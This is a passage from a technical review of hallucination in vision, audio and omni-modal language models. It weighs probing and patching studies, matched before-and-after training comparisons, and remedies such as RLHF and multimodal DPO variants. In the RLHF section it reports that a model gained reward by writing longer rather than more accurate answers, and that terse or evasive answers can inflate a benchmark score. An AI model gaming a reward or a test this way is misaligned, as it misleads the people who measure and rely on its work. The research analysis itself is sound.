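But the answer readable in the middle layers was nearly always "yes". When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers favoured "yes" in at least 95% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured the correct "no" in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that lean towards "yes" regardless of the picture would produce the same figures. Only the wrong "yes" answers are hallucinations, because they affirm something that isn't there rather than overlook something that is, and for these errors the correct answer was almost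 never readable.

Zhang then used activation patching to test whether the readable answer had any effect on the final one. This technique saves an internal vector while the model answers one question and inserts it while the model answers another. If the answer changes, the vector influences it. Zhang inserted vectors from questions that the model got right into questions that it got wrong. In two of the three models no answer flipped, including in 12,600 trials on individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL. In the third, InternVL3, only one head had a measurable effect.

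Zhang concludes that the readable answer plays no causal role, but the experiment's design makes this hard to accept. The two questions in each pair had to have different right answers. If the right answer is "yes" and the model says "no", the inserted vector must come from a question to which the model correctly said "no", and nobody would expect that vector to change the answer to "yes". The test would therefore probably have failed even if that layer completely determined the answer.

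Another patching study, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), did find effects. In each of five models, it identifies 26 to 48 components whose influence differed reliably between correct and hallucinated answers. Some mattered more when the model was right and others when it hallucinated. The components' locations suggest where to look, but do not show whether the evidence for the right answer was present.

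### Lost evidence and unused evidence

Models most clearly register evidence without using it when a sound conflicts with the picture, since blocking the picture improved the answers of three models. The case is less clear for visual details that contradict a question. Probes detected slightly more of these contradictions than the question's wording could explain, and a plain warning made Qwen2.5-Omni catch more than twice as many. Nguyen and colleagues infer that better encoders will not solve this kind of failure. Their results support that for visual details, but leave open the possibility that the models never registered the audio details that contradicted a question.

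Attributes and relations in still pictures are the best candidates for visual details that the encoder never captured. The evidence is indirect, coming from CLIP's weak scores and the errors that remained after Qin and colleagues adjusted the attention heads. A direct test would check, for each wrong answer, whether a probe can find the missing detail in the encoder's vectors for that picture, then after the adapter, and then inside the language model. The same test would help with invented objects in ordinary photographs, where the present evidence can't separate the two causes.

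Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Selvakumar and colleagues did most of their work on one with three billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. Stronger models behave differently in at least one respect, since Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 94% of the false visual details, the kind of error that the small models let pass. Like the small models, though, it was weaker with sound, and caught only 49% of the false sounds. Google's interface gives outside researchers no access to the model's internal vectors, so they cannot tell whether Gemini misheard the audio in the other cases or heard it correctly and answered anyway.

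## The same model before and after a capability is added

Tracing an error inside a model can show where it began, but not whether the model would have avoided it before it gained the extra kind of input or output. To find that out, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the new capability.

### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, developers would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation and the same data, except that one copy would also get the new kind of material. Both would then answer the same questions, using only inputs that both can process. Suppose a vision-language model wrongly reports that an absent object is present on 10% of these questions, and the copy also trained on sound does so on 13%, with no audio in the test. Apart from chance variation between training runs, the three-point rise is the effect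 of learning sound.

Matching the training is difficult. Adding recordings to the old data gives the wider model more training in total, while replacing some of the old data with recordings gives it less training on text and pictures. When developers train a finished model further, they need a control copy that gets the same further training without the new modality. Successive releases of a product, such as those in UniHall's version comparisons, differ in too many other ways to provide a matched comparison.

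The score also has to count hallucinations, not just wrong answers. Most of the studies below measured accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about hallucination.

### Vision added to a text model

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sight Beyond Text*, turned six small language models into vision-language models and then tested them on text again. They followed LLaVA's two-stage recipe, first training the adapter on 595,000 captioned images, then training the adapter and the language model together on 80,000 instructions about pictures. For the text tests, they removed the encoder and the adapter, leaving only the altered language model.

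Their main test was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. It measures factual errors, since there is no input for the answers to contradict. The table gives the multiple-choice score on which they report their largest gain. "Full" means that they adjusted all the language model's weights, and "LoRA" means that they trained a small set of added weights instead.

| Language model | Before | After, full | After, LoRA |
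|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 34.1 | 35.8 | not reported |
| Vicuna | 47.0 | 35.8 | not reported |
| LLaMA-3B | 34.6 | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| Alpaca-3B | 34.2 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA2 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA2-chat | 44.6 | 41.0 | 44.6 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that learning from pictures tends to make language models more truthful, and highlight LLaMA2's rise from 38.9% to 46.0%. But full training lowered the score by about two points on average, while LoRA raised it by three. The largest change in the table is Vicuna's loss of 11 points. Vicuna is LLaMA with extra training on conversations. The two had the same score after visual training, which seems to have removed whatever had made Vicuna more truthful. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does little for models that have already learned to follow instructions.

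Tu and colleagues helped separate the effect of the pictures from that of the extra training by training control versions of LLaMA2 on the same instructions and answers without the pictures. These controls got most of the benefit. Including the pictures added an average of 2.5 points across TruthfulQA and a test of moral judgement. Even that may overstate the pictures' contribution, because the controls had to learn answers about pictures they never received, which could itself teach a model to make things up.

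Full training did more damage to reading comprehension. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, LLaMA fell from 75.1% to 47.5% and Vicuna from 78.1% to 52.5%. Contradicting a supplied passage is closer to hallucination than repeating a misconception, but the scores may also have fallen because the models answered less reliably in the required form. With LoRA, the average loss across five tests of general ability was only 0.17 points.

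The LLaMA2 copy with the largest gain in truthfulness scored between 50 and 51 on all three versions of POPE, no better than chance. So a model can become more truthful about the world and still be unable to tell what is in a picture.

These are small models from 2023, and developers now often mix text and pictures from early in training. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares a text-only model with one of the same size that also trained on pictures, video and sound. The multimodal model did better on seven of 13 text tests, worse on five and equally well on one. It scored 0.7 points higher on average. The tests cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and several languages, but none measures hallucination or the kind of misconception that TruthfulQA targets.

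### Audio added to a vision-language model

The same report has the closest thing to the ideal comparison for sound. Qwen3-Omni's developers trained a vision-language model and an omni-modal model, each with 30 billion parameters, on identical text and visual data. They also matched the learning schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through each kind of data. The omni-modal model also trained on sound and on video with sound. The developers say they matched the computation exactly too, which is puzzling if the omni-modal model processed all the same data and more. They may mean that they matched it for the shared data.

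Six of the 12 visual tests moved by less than one point. The table shows the other six.

| Test | Without audio training | With audio training |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| MMStar (general questions about images) | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| LVBench (long videos) | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| MVBench (video understanding) | 71.9 | 69.5 |

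The average score rose by half a point, but the scores on RealWorldQA and MVBench each fell by more than two points. These two drops conflict with the developers' conclusion that a model can learn all these modalities together without getting worse at any of them. However, the gains and losses are about the same size, so they may just reflect normal variation between training runs. The developers trained one model of each kind at this scale and did not test other sizes, citing the cost.

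The matched comparison measures only accuracy. If learning sound had made the model much worse at recognizing what is in a picture, some of these scores would probably have dropped further. But a model could stay as accurate on infographics while becoming more likely to report a chair that isn't there, and only questions about absent things would reveal that change. The models compared were also base models, and the training that turns them into assistants can change how readily they make things up.

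The report does give the finished assistant's results on HallusionBench, a test built around visual illusions and misleading expectations. Qwen3-Omni scored 59.7, compared with 55.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older and larger model without audio. A model with audio can therefore do well on such a test, but the two models also differ in age, size and data. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) likewise finds the largest Qwen3.5-Omni about as accurate as Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on pictures and more accurate on video.

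These results fit the evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni inherited its habit of guessing sounds from Qwen2.5-VL.

### An extra input for the same question

Some studies keep the model fixed and change only its input. Kim and colleagues found that six older models were usually more accurate with only the picture or only the sound than with both. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the sound helped Qwen3-Omni on some questions and hurt it on others. Within a single modality, the models Dong and colleagues tested on long videos did better with more frames.

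Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, tested the effect of a second picture. They used VSTAR, which asks about small objects in large photographs. The model, Qwen3-VL 8B, first wrote a hint describing an image that would help it answer. It then answered under one of three conditions, with the original photograph and the hint available in all of them:

- With no further image, it was right 60.2% of the time.
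- With a second copy of the photograph, it was right 58.6% of the time.
- With a picture that an image generator had drawn from the hint, it was right 49.7% of the time.

With the second copy, the model answered about three fewer of the 191 questions correctly, a difference that could easily be chance. With the drawn picture, it got 28 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with the hint alone, and got only eight right that it had missed before. The harm came from the content of the extra picture, since having two pictures made little difference.

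Adding an image to the input can help or harm the same model, depending on whether the image is true to the scene. For 43 of the VSTAR questions, the hint asked for a close-up, and Yu and colleagues compared a real crop of the photograph with a generated one. The model scored 72.1% with the real crop and 51.2% with the generated one. On three other kinds of puzzle, a correct helper image raised its accuracy by 2.1 to 5.1 points, while images generated from its own hints lowered it by 1.1 to 4.7 points.

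### Longer reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model also widens its output, by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* found more hallucination in eight such models than in the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. The increase appeared on tests of perception (MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL) and at both three and seven billion parameters.

On four of the tests, the original models did best, followed by models trained only by reinforcement learning, and then by those that had first learned to imitate worked examples. A related test, RH-Bench, has 500 perception questions, and a language model marks the open-ended answers. Among the six larger reasoning models, the four trained by reinforcement learning alone averaged 62.0%, while the two that had also imitated examples averaged 57.5% and gave answers about 46% longer. Among the three smaller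 models, however, the one that had imitated examples came second. The models' developers used different data, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of either answer length or training method.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* attributes the extra hallucination to declining attention to the picture. The reasoning models put less weight on the picture positions and more on the instruction positions, particularly in deeper layers, and the shift grew as the reasoning got longer. Some of the decline occurs because longer reasoning adds positions that share the attention. If the picture takes up 900 positions and the text 100, and a model weights them all equally, the picture gets 90% of the attention. After the model has written another 800 tokens, the picture gets 50%, even though the model still weights every position equally. A falling share also does not establish that the model has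 stopped using the picture, because small weights can matter a great deal, as Selvakumar and colleagues found when they blocked attention to sound.

To test length more directly, the same study changed how long a trained model reasoned. One method averaged the model's internal vectors separately for long and short reasoning, then added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing. As reasoning got longer, accuracy typically rose and then fell on both perception and mathematics questions, but it peaked at a shorter length for perception. Removing the content of the reasoning lowered accuracy on both. However, questions that prompt long reasoning may be harder, so the added vector could reflect difficulty as well as length.

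The study also proposes a summary score, RH-AUC, which is the area under the curve when a model's perception score is plotted against its reasoning score at several lengths, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If each model's own lowest and highest scores set the scale, the result is hard to interpret, because a model gets 0.5 whether its perception rises or falls steadily as its reasoning improves. The nine published scores lie between 0.46 and 0.63.

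Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, found a similar rise and fall with a simpler method. They interrupted three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and demanded an immediate answer, so that for each model and question, only the amount written beforehand changed. On HallusionBench and MMStar, accuracy rose at first and then fell by just over two points from its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning. This is a much milder effect than hallucination growing steadily with length.

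In one of the three models, Vision-R1, 55% of the remaining errors were misreadings of the picture and 33% were errors of logic. Tian and colleagues report that stopping earlier could have prevented many of the misreadings, but they counted an error as recoverable if the model was right at any earlier stopping point. A model that guessed independently among four options at five stopping points would be right at least once 76% of the time. The two-point drop is the better measure because it also includes the answers that further reasoning corrected.

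They give the same explanation, that the model attends less to the picture as it reasons, and they have better evidence for it. When they inserted the picture again at four points in the reasoning, attention to it jumped and accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. Written reminders to look at the picture again also helped, but less.

Results from newer models only partly support the claim that reasoning increases hallucination. The version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons at length scored 62.8 on HallusionBench, compared with 59.7 for the version that answers directly, but it did slightly worse on all three long-video tests. When Yu and colleagues switched reasoning on in Qwen3-VL 8B, its accuracy rose by 15.8 points on charts and 2.5 on visual mathematics but fell by 7.6 on questions about robots and their surroundings. The effect appears to depend on the task and the training.

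All these results concern final answers, which can hide whether the reasoning was accurate. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives examples of models that misdescribe a picture in their reasoning but still answer correctly, and one example of an accurate description that leads to a wrong answer. *MM-THEBench* (2026) scores the individual reasoning steps and finds most of them free of hallucination, with scores generally above 90 out of 100 for models trained to reason. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step scored slightly higher. A longer chain of reasoning still has more chances to contain a hallucination, so the share of answers containing one can rise even if the rate per claim does not.

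### Learning to generate images

Training a model that interprets images to generate them as well might change how accurately it interprets them, even when it isn't generating one. Generating an image before answering a question might also change the answer.

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired unified models, which can both interpret and generate images, with vision-language models that only interpret them. It tested both kinds on 3,000 questions about subjects such as charts, geometry, puzzles and optical illusions. When the unified models answered directly, without generating an image, 13 out of 17 did worse than the models they were paired with. The median change was a loss of 2.5 points.

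The pairs vary in quality because Wen and colleagues used the closest available substitute when a unified model had no suitable parent. Of the four models that did better than their partners, three (BAGEL, Janus-Pro and AIA) were paired with substitutes. Two other models, JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL, have identical published scores in all seven categories, probably because of a copying error. The table shows three models paired with the models they were built from and two paired with substitutes.

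| Unified model | Partner | Partner's score | Answering directly | Drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.5 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| UAE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.4 | 30.9 | not tested |
| MammothModa2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.8 | 30.0 | not tested |
| BAGEL | LLaVA-OneVision (substitute) | 33.4 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| Show-o2 | LLaVA-OneVision (substitute) | 33.4 | 31.6 | 26.6 |

All three models with true parents lost accuracy, but part of MammothModa2's loss looks like a failure to answer in the right form. It scored 0% on 200 geometry questions, compared with its parent's 39%. Those questions account for 2.6 of the 7.8 points it lost.

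Wen and colleagues argue that drawing and understanding interfere with each other inside the model. They reject the alternative explanation that the models forgot old skills, because the models' developers kept training them on questions about pictures. This evidence is inconclusive, because those questions may have been worse than the ones the parent model learned from, and no control copy got the same further training without drawing.

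Studies that control the training find that teaching a model to generate images can reduce hallucination. *UnifiedVisual* (2025) kept 120,000 image-understanding examples fixed and added between zero and 120,000 image-generation examples. The model's F1 score on POPE rose as the number of generation examples increased. This comparison has the advantage of using a hallucination test, but the model with the most generation data trained on twice as many examples in total as the model with none, and F1 rewards a habit of answering yes.

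Zhang and Li (2025), in *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models*, offer a reason why results differ. They found that training a model to both understand and generate pictures could improve each ability when the model represented input and output pictures in similar ways. When they distorted the input vectors with a reversible transformation, which loses no information, the benefit shrank and the two tasks sometimes interfered with each other. The effect of learning to generate pictures therefore depends at least partly on how the model is designed to represent them.

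What a model is trained to generate also matters. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) reports that training models to produce several representations of an image, such as depth maps, improved their understanding, including on hallucination tests. An earlier method that trained models to reconstruct images improved their image generation but not their understanding.

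### Drawing before answering

Models usually answer less accurately when they draw an image first. In *UniG2U-Bench*, six of the seven unified models tested with and without drawing scored lower when they drew first, and the average drop across all seven was 2.8 points. Yu and colleagues tested 13 combinations of a vision-language model and an image generator on ten tasks. Accuracy fell in 106 of the 130 results, and the average loss was 3.7 points. The answering model's weights never changed, so these losses can't be due to additional training, which complicates other comparisons.

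One photograph in Yu and colleagues' study contains a small blue stool, but the generated picture shows a large white one, and the model relies on that picture to answer. The answer repeats the drawing's hallucination, so it contradicts the photograph but agrees with the generated picture, which is also in the model's input. In a sample of failures that the researchers examined by hand, however, only 28% began with a faulty drawing. Another 66% began with a hint that specified the wrong picture, such as a close-up that left out the relevant object.

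Whether the models are forced to draw also affects their accuracy. When Qwen3-VL could choose whether to draw, it requested a picture for 2% to 12% of questions, and its accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of its score without drawing.

The one clear exception to the losses was questions about whether an object would fit somewhere, where accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 combinations, by as much as 23.8 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that drawing the object in place shows directly whether it fits. But in their own control, which held the hint constant, adding the generated picture raised Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy by only 1.9 points, well within chance. This makes their explanation doubtful, and most of the gain may come from planning in words first.

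Mazes and sliding puzzles are another possible exception. BAGEL's accuracy on mazes rose from 2.1% to 28.1% when it drew each step. However, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* that such procedures leak part of the answer, because they stop after the number of moves in the shortest solution. When they required complete solutions and sorted the puzzles by difficulty, generated aids helped unified models on some easy puzzles but did not reliably help on harder ones.

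The researchers also gave models correct aids, such as a maze with a coordinate grid drawn over it. With these, Qwen3.5-9B, which only interprets images, went from 25% to 90% on easy mazes and from zero to 6% on hard ones. Most of the open unified models stayed near zero even with correct aids, so poor drawing is only part of their problem.

A model's images can be more reliable than its text. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested ChatGPT-5's ability to recall film posters from memory, both in words and as images. The descriptions failed 45% of the items on a checklist and the images about 6%. Roughly three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were invented or incorrect details. These are factual errors because the model had no poster in its input. The study did not compare a model before and after it gained the ability to generate images.

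| Change | Comparison | Direction of effect | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision added to a text model | Tu and colleagues: six models tested on text before and after | Truthfulness lower on average with full training, higher with LoRA | Most of the gain came from the written instructions |
| Audio added to a vision-language model | *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*: two models with matched training | Accuracy up by 0.5 points on average, with two clear losses | No hallucination test, and one training run of each kind |
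| Second picture added to the same question | Yu and colleagues: repeated photograph or generated picture, same hint | No clear change with a repeat, 10.5 points lower with a generated picture on VSTAR | One answering model, and no clear effect on two other tests |
| Training to reason at length | *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*: eight models and their parents | More hallucination in all eight | Additional training on different data |
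| More reasoning by the same model | Tian and colleagues: three models interrupted at different points | Accuracy up at first, then down by about two points | Final answers only |
| Image generation learned | Wen and colleagues: 17 unified models and their partners | Accuracy lower in 13 | Substitute partners and additional training |
| Image-generation data added | *UnifiedVisual*: fixed understanding data | POPE F1 higher | Up to twice as much training, and F1 rewards answering yes |
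| Drawing before answering | Yu and colleagues: 13 combinations on ten tasks | Accuracy lower in 106 of 130 results | Models had to draw even when it was no use |

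## Remedies applied in training

Developers can try to reduce hallucination by changing the data a model learns from or how training rewards its answers. But the hallucination rate also falls when a model answers "no" more often or writes less. Judging a remedy therefore requires checking what the model still reports correctly, and whether an improvement with pictures also occurs with sound.

### Breaking up familiar pairs

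Spurious correlations come from the training data, so one remedy is to change how often things appear together in it. In the earlier imaginary set of clips, a model could correctly name the sound from the picture alone 99% of the time. If developers replaced half of the soundtracks with random ones, this shortcut would work only about half the time, and the model would have to use the sound to do better.

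Balancing the data in this way can also cause errors, because the usual pairings are real. In the earlier example, 90% of the dogs on screen bark, and the muffled soundtrack is four times as likely if the dog is silent as if it is barking. A model trained on ordinary footage puts the chance of barking at 69%. A model trained on footage in which only half of the dogs bark would put it at 20% and answer "no", which would be wrong for 69% of such clips in ordinary use. Balanced data should therefore raise hallucination resistance but lower perception accuracy where the evidence is weak.

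Developers can also add questions whose right answer is "no". Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) did something similar with LLaVA in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, adding 83,000 yes-or-no questions from VQA-v2. This dataset uses counterfactual pairs, in which two similar photographs need different answers to the same question. Not all of the added questions ask whether something is present.

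LLaVA's F1 score on POPE rose from 76.0% to 82.0%, and its score on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination in open-ended answers, rose from 1.3 to 2.0 out of 6. But its score on LLaVA-Bench, which measures general answer quality, fell from 81.0 to 30.4. The model had probably learned to answer everything in a word or two, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. When they also added multiple-choice questions and captions to the training data, the LLaVA-Bench score recovered to 86.3 and the POPE score reached 82.7%, while the MMHal-Bench score fell to 1.8.

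### Rewards that favour long answers

The same work was an early attempt to reduce hallucination with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sun and colleagues spent about $3,000 to collect 10,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. They told annotators to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the two tied. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusted LLaVA to produce answers that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

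The reward model was itself a version of LLaVA and often missed hallucinations, so during training LLaVA earned higher rewards by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones. To fix this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model extra facts, such as five human-written captions of the photograph. They also subtracted points for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

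| Training of the 7B model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, ordinary reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, with extra facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers seem better without reducing hallucination. Adding the extra facts and penalties raised the MMHal-Bench score by 0.3 points, but the POPE score fell. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so chance could account for much of the gain. Sun and colleagues also report a 60% improvement over other models on MMHal-Bench, but this figure is hard to interpret because they had picked questions that made an earlier LLaVA hallucinate.

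One of their examples of a more helpful answer may contain a hallucination. A photograph includes the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the reference answer, based on the slogan, is only that the photograph shows an airport in Houston. The RLHF model names George Bush Intercontinental Airport, but Houston has more than one airport, so the slogan alone doesn't support the name.

### Preference training that ignores the picture

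Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on the pairs of answers directly. For a picture or sound m, a question q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss that training tries to lower is

loss = −log σ(β·[log(p(y⁺|m,q)/p₀(y⁺|m,q)) − log(p(y⁻|m,q)/p₀(y⁻|m,q))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy made before training gives it. The first ratio measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to that difference.

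At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's. The bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to about 0.63.

This formula does not compare one picture with another. If the preferred answers tend to be more cautious or more fluent, the model can lower its loss by learning that style, whatever the picture shows. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *mDPO*, where they trained Bunny, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the pictures and once without. The version trained without pictures scored about the same or slightly higher on MMHal-Bench.

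Their remedy adds a second loss that keeps the answer fixed and changes the picture:

image loss = −log σ(β·[log(p(y⁺|m,q)/p₀(y⁺|m,q)) − log(p(y⁺|m⁻,q)/p₀(y⁺|m⁻,q))])

Here m⁻ is a random crop of the photograph. If the model learns only a style, y⁺ becomes more probable by the same factor with either picture, so the bracket stays at zero and this loss stays at log 2. To lower this loss, the model has to respond differently to the two pictures.

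A third term stops the preferred answer from becoming less probable. This matters because DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. For example, the loss falls if the preferred answer becomes half as probable as before and the rejected one becomes a tenth as probable.

The table gives results as percentages. AMBER's "coverage" is the share of a picture's annotated objects that the description mentions.

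| Model | Training | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object | AMBER: answers with a hallucination | AMBER: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

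Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor, but Bunny left out about a ninth of the objects it had previously mentioned, so part of its improvement may come from naming fewer objects. The LLaVA result is better evidence for the method, because that model hallucinated less while mentioning as many real objects as before.

Response-level rates like these fall easily when answers get shorter. In results that Wang and colleagues quote for comparison, EOS, which teaches a model when to stop writing, cut LLaVA's AMBER rate from 36.4% to 22.7% and its coverage from 51.0% to 49.1%. HSA-DPO, another preference method, cut the 13B LLaVA's share of answers with an invented object from 46.3% to 5.2% and its coverage from 51.0% to 47.3%.

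### Similar pictures as the rejected input

A random crop may be too easy to tell from a whole photograph, so a model could learn to lower its confidence whenever a picture looks cropped, without checking whether the answer fits the picture. *Re-Align* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar photograph instead of a crop.

The procedure starts with an answer from a stronger model and masks the words for objects, attributes and relations. A program then retrieves the most similar pictures from the training set. Given one of these pictures, the model being trained fills in the blanks, and its completed text becomes the rejected answer. In the paper's illustration, the original answer describes a man and his dog "jogging or walking" along a shoreline, and the completion describes them "walking or standing". If a completion is too close in meaning to the original (a similarity of 0.95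 or more), the program tries the next picture. Training then combines DPO with an image loss in which the retrieved picture serves as m⁻.

| Model | POPE random: before | POPE random: after | POPE adversarial: before | POPE adversarial: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88.1 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 88.1 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.8 | 90.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
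| Janus-Pro-1B | 85.5 | 87.5 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 88.4 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 86.3 |

The gains are small, and POPE's faulty labels could account for changes of this size. The gains are mostly smaller on the adversarial version, which tests familiar pairings most directly. Janus-Pro can generate pictures as well as interpret them, so the method at least works in a model with more kinds of output. However, Xing and colleagues tested only its answers about pictures.

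The retrieved pictures seem to add little to ordinary DPO. With DPO alone on the same answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 88.2% on the random version, about half a point lower than with the pictures, and 85.2% on the adversarial one, slightly higher than with them. Xing and colleagues also varied the weight of the image loss, but the published scores for three weights are identical on all five tests, which suggests a copying error. General ability mostly held up. The one clear exception was LLaVA-1.6, which fell from 59.9% to 57.3% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs.

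Their comparison also shows that a method's measured effect depends heavily on the test. mDPO sharply reduced hallucination in LLaVA's descriptions but changed the model's POPE scores by at most 0.1 points. HSA-DPO nearly eliminated invented objects from descriptions, yet it lowered the 13B model's POPE scores by 1.7 to 3.1 points.

### Preference training for picture and sound

*OmniDPO* applies the same idea to omni-modal models. Chen and colleagues started with 1,076 videos that had a soundtrack. One model wrote a summary of the sound, and another described the video twice, first with that summary and then without it. The first description became the preferred answer and the second the rejected one. In their example, the preferred answer describes a band singing for a music video, while the rejected one describes the band posing silently for a photo shoot. Two annotators checked each sample,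 which left 9,141 pairs.

To make the model use its inputs, they also added random noise to the video or to the sound. The full loss is

loss = DPO loss + λ_V·video loss + λ_A·audio loss

Both new terms have the same form as the image loss in mDPO. The video loss compares the probability of the preferred answer given the clean video with its probability given a noisy version, and the audio loss does the same with the soundtrack. The weights of the two terms, λ_V and λ_A, were both 1.

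Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o 2.6 in this way. The AVHBench results below are perception accuracy and hallucination resistance, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Training | Visible things: accuracy | Visible things: resistance | Sounds: accuracy | Sounds: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 88.6 | 59.7 | 98.8 | 36.4 |
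| Qwen2.5-Omni | DPO on text answers | 83.0 | 60.4 | 94.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | OmniDPO | 78.7 | 90.1 | 94.9 | 60.1 |
| MiniCPM-o | None | 78.8 | 70.6 | 78.6 | 67.0 |
| MiniCPM-o | DPO on text answers | 78.9 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 70.5 |
| MiniCPM-o | OmniDPO | 81.2 | 72.5 | 80.7 | 72.7 |

Qwen2.5-Omni became much better at rejecting absent things, but it also missed more things that were present, and its perception accuracy for visible things fell by almost 10 points. MiniCPM-o improved less at rejecting absent things, but its perception accuracy did not fall.

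Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, can separate a better ability from a weaker habit of answering yes. It treats a model's evidence for present and absent things as two bell curves of equal width, with the model answering yes above some threshold. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

distance = z(perception accuracy) + z(hallucination resistance)

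where z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that share lies. For visible things, Qwen2.5-Omni's distance rose from 1.4 to 2.1, a real improvement. For sounds it stayed at 1.9. If the bell curves are a fair approximation, training did not make the model any better at telling present sounds from absent ones, and only made it slower to say yes. MiniCPM-o's distance for sounds rose from 1.2 to 1.5.

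On the CMM test from *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, Qwen2.5-Omni's overall resistance rose from 70.2% to 74.7% and its perception accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3%. DPO on text answers alone, without the noisy inputs, produced most of the resistance gain, reaching 73.3%. Chen and colleagues state that both measures improved in every category, but their figures include exceptions. In the category where a sound can lead the model to report something that isn't visible, such as lightning after thunder, resistance rose only from 39.5% to 41.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni and fell from 34.5% to 32.5% for MiniCPM-o. Qwen2.5-Omni gained 30 points on AVHBench's test of nearly the same error, so a remedy's effect can evidently vary greatly from one set of clips to another.

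To test whether gains carry over between modalities, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with only one of the new losses. These are its resistance scores on CMM.

| Training | Picture only | Sound only | Picture and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 78.0 | 90.5 |
| Audio loss only | 82.5 | 82.5 | 93.5 |
| Video loss only | 88.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| Full OmniDPO | 89.5 | 83.5 | 94.5 |

Training the model to use the video made it far more likely to invent sounds. The training loss for audio slightly lowered its resistance to hallucination about pictures, but with 200 questions the drop could be due to chance. A remedy for one modality can therefore cause hallucination in another, which is a risk for developers who reuse methods from vision-language models.

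OmniDPO's effect on longer answers is less clear because the questions in AVHBench and CMM need only a yes or no. Accuracy on two general tests of audio and visual reasoning rose by an average of 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6% for MiniCPM-o, so the training did not cause a broad loss of ability.

### Swapped soundtracks

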